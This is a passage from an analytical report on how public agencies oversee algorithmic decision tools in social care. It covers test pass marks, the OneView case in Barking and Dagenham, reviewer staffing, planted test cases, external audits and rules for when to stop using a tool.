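Dignity is another reason to involve a human in the decision. The CJEU describes a credit score as a prediction based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A frail woman might accept that eight out of ten people like her can live alone safely, yet reasonably expect someone to consider whether she can. This argument concerns how an agency treats her as well as whether it reaches the right answer, so evidence that reviewers make mistakes does not defeat it. However, a reviewer who approves a decision to refuse her care in a few seconds has not considered her as an individual either.

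The most practical reason is that people can recognise exceptions. Reuben Binns, whom both Green and the Dutch authority cite, argues that individual justice requires human judgement because an algorithm applies general patterns, while a person considers the circumstances of the case. Green answers that an agency should change any tool that ignores something essential. That would help Daniel, because an agency can easily add questions about meals and insulin to its form.

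Asking more questions would not work for every unusual situation. If 500 different circumstances each affected one client in 10,000, together they would affect about 5% of clients, but no agency could ask everyone 500 extra questions. A caseworker who talks to the client can discover the circumstance that matters. The Australian Ombudsman has proposed letting officials replace a clinically inappropriate funding level, which would allow them to act on what the caseworker learns. Green's objection still applies when the same exception recurs.

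## Organising oversight: staff, measurements and the decision to stop

Green wants an agency to show that a tool improves decisions, and that people can oversee it, before using it on anyone. To do this, the agency needs test cases, trained reviewers and a record of how decisions turned out without the tool. It also has to decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tool.

In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS lists common assumptions that lead organisations to skip this work, such as the belief that reviewers will make up for a tool's shortcomings. Watson for Oncology, IBM software that recommended cancer treatments, sometimes gave unsafe advice. Its providers relied on doctors to notice, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS also warns that organisations that rely on human checks may put off testing the tool properly.

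### Setting a pass mark before the test

In September 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, an English organisation that promotes evidence-based practice, published a test of predictive models with a pass mark its researchers had set beforehand. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), practitioners in each of four local authorities chose two outcomes to predict. One was whether a child whose case the council had closed without action would come back within 12 months and then need a child protection plan or go into care. The researchers built 24 models, some of which also used the text of social workers' reports, and tested them on past cases left out of the training data.

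The pass mark was an "average precision" of 0.65. To calculate this, a researcher ranks the children from highest to lowest predicted risk. For each child who had the outcome, the researcher works out what share of the children up to and including that child had it, and finally averages those shares. If only the first and fourth children on a list had the outcome, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of all the children who had the outcome, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes.

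None of the 24 models reached the pass mark of 0.65, which the researchers already considered too low for real use. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong. Adding the text of reports improved the performance of some models but worsened that of others.

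The models would have looked better on another measure, the area under the curve. Ten of them scored above 0.65, mostly because they correctly identified children who were not at risk, which is easy when few children are at risk. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children are at risk. A model with their average error rates would find 10 of the 50 and wrongly flag 15 other children. It would be right about 945 children, or 94.5%, but a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 950.

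The What Works test assessed the models alone, so it does not show that every such model is useless. In the Colorado trial, children did better when workers could combine a score with what they knew. But the What Works result does mean that whoever is selling a tool should have to show that it works. CYP Now advises services to ask about a tool's false positives, false negatives and bias against particular groups before they decide to use it.

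A home care agency could run a similar test by sending independent assessors to 400 applicants without telling the assessors the tool's results. If 20 of those results are wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The agency should therefore decide beforehand whether the whole range has to fall below its limit. It also needs separate limits for missed needs and unneeded services.

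### What happened to the alerts in Barking and Dagenham

Companies selling predictive tools objected that their systems draw on more kinds of data than the What Works models did, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024). The Institute had studied one of these systems, Xantura's OneView, in the London borough of Barking and Dagenham between May and September 2020. The contract was worth £1.025 million over an initial four years. Xantura's chief executive, Wajid Shafiq, answered the What Works test by citing the children's commissioner for England, who believed innovative uses of data could help agencies make better decisions.

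OneView combined records from social care, housing, benefits and education. It produced written summaries of what the council knew about a person or family, and alerts about people who might soon become homeless, go into hospital or need more help from children's services. One kind of alert about children required both a predicted probability above 80% and a specific event, such as an exclusion from school. Frontline teams received the alerts by email every week or fortnight, with a link to the summary. Before contacting a family, a worker had to check whether a colleague was already helping them.

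Staff used the system unevenly. One manager made the summaries compulsory, while another did not push workers to open them. Most of the frontline children's workers the Institute interviewed did not value the summaries or alerts. They doubted the predictions and could not see which factors had produced them. The system also sometimes matched people to the wrong household, especially in hostels and shared houses. Staff meeting a family for the first time saw more use for a summary because they knew less about the family.

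A separate part of OneView for the pandemic was more successful. Staff filtered residents by Covid-19 risk factors and phoned those who might need support. The Institute attributes this partly to a narrow purpose and to risk factors that staff could see. Finding people who meet known criteria is also easier than predicting which family will reach a crisis.

When the council bought the system, it hoped to save £1.2 million a year by the third year but set no other targets. Its report of December 2019, written after several models had gone live, listed six "factors of success". Two were about adoption of the software, three were about users' confidence in it and the decisions about it, and only one was about better services. The report gave no way to measure any of them. In the same report, the council expected the time spent gathering information on a child's case to fall by 10%, from 6 hours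 to 5.4. In another document two months later, it promised a 40% reduction in effort.

The council's strongest evidence came from old records, where 88% of the alerts the model would have issued concerned children who later went into care. This is far better than the What Works models' results, but it measures only the share of alerts that were right, not how many children went into care without an alert or whether an alert would have helped anyone. One interviewee told the researchers, "We know it's working but we don't know how."

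The council paused the children's alerts in January 2020, four months after they began, and the homelessness and hospital alerts that April. It did so because of a lack of capacity and the pandemic, without anyone having established whether the alerts worked. The rest of the system continued. In a foreword to the 2024 study, the council's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote that the council had since procured the platform again with a different methodology and a new business case. She said the platform's benefits so far had come mainly from sharing data, and that the council still hoped to use more advanced analytics to find people who need early help.

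Suppliers' success stories are a poor substitute for a council's own measurements. In June 2019 a partner at EY, the consultancy that ran the OneView project, wrote that the system had supported good outcomes in Hackney, another London borough. Later that year Hackney dropped its Xantura tool for finding families who needed help because it "did not realise the expected benefits", Community Care reports.

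### A trial beside existing practice

A tool that passes a test on old records can still make decisions worse in a busy office. The EDPS criticises the assumption that people and machines together always do better than either alone, because a poor combination can be as slow as a person and as inflexible as a computer.

An agency can test a tool by running it silently at first. Staff decide as before, and only the evaluators see the tool's results. This shows where staff and the tool disagree before the tool affects anyone. Missouri's double scoring revealed such disagreements, which Amsterdam's pilot could not do. If the silent run goes well, the agency can show the results to a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

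To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 7%, such a trial needs about 1,350 cases in each half, or 2,700 in all. An agency that makes 20,000 decisions a year would reach that number in seven weeks. Independently assessing whether each decision was right would be the larger burden, taking 2,700 hours if each case takes an hour.

The comparison should include simpler remedies too. Social Finance, a non-profit organisation that helps English councils use data, describes a council that wanted an algorithm to find children who would not be ready for school. Interviews with more than 30 practitioners and families showed that health visitors mostly needed information the council already had. Social Finance recommended sharing that information instead of building the algorithm.

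Before the trial begins, the agency should name the people who will run the arrangement. A service director sets the pass mark and can withdraw the tool. A technical lead records every change to the tool and can recalculate past results. A third person manages the reviewers' training and workload but has no target for how many cases they clear. Social Finance asks who will change the algorithm and whether the council has the expertise to do so. If only the supplier has that expertise, the council will struggle to correct the tool quickly or to check the supplier's repairs. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommends that councils secure access to the model and its data when they buy the tool.

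### Staffing the review

Suppose the agency makes 20,000 decisions a year and wants a reviewer to spend 30 minutes on each. The reviews take 10,000 hours. A full-time reviewer who works 220 days of seven and a half hours has 1,650 hours, so the agency needs about six reviewers. If training, meetings and feedback leave each of them only 1,300 hours for files, it needs nearly eight. If it hires two and still expects them to read everything, each file gets about 10 minutes, even if they spend all their working hours on files.

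Alternatively, the agency can read fewer files more thoroughly. It selects cases that meet a rule, known as a trigger, and a random sample of the rest. For home care, sensible triggers include any refusal or large cut, a score within a point or two of a threshold, contradictory answers, and an objection from the client or the assessor.

Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 results are wrong. The triggers select 2,000 cases, which contain 400 of the errors, and the agency adds 1,000 random cases from the other 18,000. Reviewers who read everything at 30 minutes per case catch 60% of errors, while those who have an hour per case catch 75%. Both groups wrongly change 2% of the correct results they see.

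| | Full review | Triggered cases plus random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Reviewer hours | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong results corrected | 600 | 325 |
| Right results spoiled | 380 | 51 |
| Wrong results at the end | 780 | 726 |

The smaller team corrects fewer errors, but slightly fewer remain after its review because it has fewer chances to change correct results to wrong ones. With these hit rates, full review leaves fewer errors only if the false alarm rate is below about 1.7%. These figures are invented, and an agency has to measure its own before choosing. An agency may still prefer full review if the errors corrected are missed needs and most of the errors introduced are unneeded services.

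Each arrangement misses different errors. The EDPS notes that reviewers who read every file become less vigilant when errors are rare, so they may miss the unusual case that full review is supposed to catch. Triggers miss problems their designers did not foresee. Daniel's form has no question about meals or insulin, so an allocation of 14 hours of care could be consistent with all his answers and not come near a threshold. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a tool will detect cases it cannot handle and pass them to a person. A trigger based on the tool's confidence score therefore misses cases where the tool is wrong but the score is high.

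A random sample can reveal such unforeseen errors, but it helps few of the people they affect. In the example, the sample contains about 33 wrong results, while 567 others in the pool go unread. The EDPS adds that reviewers often examine a sample only after the decisions have taken effect. A care agency can avoid this by holding the sampled letters until someone has checked them. It also needs to sample more heavily from small groups of clients, because they would otherwise contribute too few files to show a pattern.

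The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many errors remain. If reviewers find 25 errors in the 1,000 random files and normally catch three-quarters, the sample probably contains about 33. That suggests about 600 errors in the whole pool of 18,000 files, with a plausible range of roughly 370 to 830. Full review gives no comparable estimate unless somebody checks the reviewers.

It is not always lawful to review a sample of decisions instead of each one. A Medicare Advantage insurer must have a qualified professional review every refusal based on medical necessity. In the EU, decisions that nobody reads are solely automated and need a legal basis. An agency might still be able to check only a sample of its approvals if people decide all the refusals.

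### Measuring the reviewers

The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works, because without them a review can become a formality. Four measures are practical for a care agency, but each can mislead when used alone.

#### Override rate and time per case

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises doubts about whether the officers were judging independently. But if the tool was right 95% of the time and the officers changed only its mistakes, the same figure would reflect perfect oversight. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are wrong, and two reviewers each override 50 results, a rate of 5%. A careful reviewer might correct 30 of the errors, while a careless one who picks files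 at random would correct only two or three.

An agency can use time per case to spot reviews that were too quick to be real, since nobody can read a long file in 10 seconds. A longer time proves little, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. An average can also hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 80 files and 130 minutes on each of 20 others, the average is still the planned 30 minutes. The agency should look at the whole range of times and should not make the average a target, because staff could meet it by waiting before they click.

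#### A second assessment

A second professional can assess the same client and compare conclusions with the first. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of this "four-eyes" check. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. This suits cases where there is time for careful review, but the first judgement can influence the second. In the other, the two work at the same time without seeing each other's conclusions.

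Even independent assessors agree partly by chance. If each approves 90% of applicants at random, they will both approve 81% and both refuse 1%, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

If the assessors agree on 90% of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This means their agreement is less than halfway between the 82% expected by chance and perfect agreement.

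Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong. If the file they read omits Daniel's poor eyesight, both may conclude that 14 hours are enough. The second assessor should therefore meet at least some of the clients. When the two disagree, someone still has to find out who is right.

#### Planted cases

An agency can measure the hit rate directly by planting files with known errors among the real ones. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the idea because it keeps people alert and gives them feedback as well as a score.

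If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the hit rate is 60%, and the 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100),

or about 50% to 70%. Narrowing this to 5 points either side would take about 370 planted cases. The total should not be used to rank staff. If six reviewers share the 100 cases, each sees about 17, and one who catches 10 could have a true hit rate anywhere from 36% to 78%.

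The kind of error matters as much as the number. The 60 catches might break down like this:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers on the form contradict each other | 40 | 38 |
| The score does not follow from the written rule | 30 | 20 |
| A case note mentions a need that the form leaves out | 30 | 2 |

These reviewers check forms well but hardly ever notice a missing need. If most of the tool's real errors are missing needs, the reviewers will catch far fewer than 60% of errors in practice. The agency should therefore model its planted errors on successful appeals and on mistakes that second assessors have found, in similar proportions. Planted files cannot reproduce a conversation with the client, so they test only the review done on paper.

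A test containing only wrong results would reward a reviewer who overrides everything, so the agency also needs correct files, and more of them than wrong ones. When 5% of results are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly change fewer than 3.2% of correct results (the false alarm rate). If they wrongly change 3 of 100 correct files in a test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%, so the agency can't tell whether review is helping. Estimating a false alarm rate of about 2% to within one percentage point takes roughly 750 correct files.

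Staff should know that the agency plants cases, but not which cases are planted. The software must also stop a planted decision from reaching a real client's record. When reviewers miss many errors of one kind, the agency should follow the EDPS's advice on failures and look for causes in the design, the procedures and the workload before blaming the person who missed them.

### Auditors and clients' representatives

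The people who run a tool should not be the only ones to judge it. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of both the software and its reviewers. These audits would examine how much the reviewers rely on the software's results, when they see those results, and whether their managers welcome disagreement. An auditor should not work for the supplier or report to the director who chose the tool. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit auditors' terms or rotate auditors so that they do not grow too close to the organisation. Laux would also have organisations publish their tests of how well human oversight performs.

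Independent oversight does not help much without access and authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades and set up an external advisory group, which had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help, but Ofqual demanded confidentiality. A care agency's auditor needs access to the exact version of the tool and to the decisions before and after review, as well as the right to publish. The agency should have to answer each finding by a fixed date.

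Clients' representatives know things that an auditor cannot get from the data, such as what happens in a home when an hour of help is lost. This knowledge helps in deciding how many unneeded services to accept to avoid one missed need. Representatives can also suggest triggers, write realistic planted cases and point out questions that clients often misunderstand. In Barking and Dagenham, the Ada Lovelace Institute found no evidence that residents or frontline staff had helped to define success, and the council's criteria did not mention better outcomes for residents.

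One precedent for consulting the people affected is *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020), which drew partly on a workshop with 10 family members who had experience of children's services. According to Community Care, the review concluded that people likely to be affected by such systems should be involved, with their consent, in developing them. Ten people cannot represent everyone, and those who find meetings difficult may be the ones whose needs the form misses. Paying participants, visiting them at home and including carers would widen the range of people consulted. Participants' experience cannot establish an error rate, so the agency needs the random sample as well as their advice.

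### Conditions for stopping

Before launching a tool, an agency should write down the conditions for stopping its use, while nobody's reputation depends on it. Later, the money already spent and the shortage of staff become reasons to continue. *The problematic rise of predictive analytics in child welfare*, a briefing paper on British policy up to 2025, finds that authorities increasingly see prediction as a way to target scarce resources, despite early criticism.

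A simple limit, such as stopping when more than 5% of sampled results are wrong, would react too often to chance. Suppose the agency checks 250 random cases a quarter, with two independent assessors so that few errors escape them. Even if the true error rate were an acceptable 4%, the sample would exceed 5% in about one quarter out of five. A better rule uses the range of plausible error rates:

- with 5 errors or fewer, the whole range lies below 5%, and the tool continues;
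- with 6 to 19, the result is uncertain, so people review every refusal and cut while the agency checks a larger sample;
- with 20 or more, the whole range lies above 5%, and the tool stops.

This rule still takes time to detect a problem. A tool with a true error rate of 8% would reach 20 errors in only about half of all quarters, so the middle band must include extra protection for clients.

In some cases, an agency should stop using a tool without waiting for the quarterly count. If someone confirms that the software ignores diabetes, the agency should suspend it at once for every client with diabetes. The agency should also stop using the tool if it has not carried out the quarterly check or has too few reviewers to do the work it promised. Otherwise, an agency could keep a tool running by failing to measure it.

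An agency can stop using a tool only if it can still make decisions another way. It has to keep enough assessors who can set care hours without the tool, give them regular practice, and sign a contract that lets it leave without a large penalty. Clients should keep their existing care during the change. The agency also needs to preserve the old results and the version of the software that produced them, because clients who lost care may have claims long after it stops using the tool.
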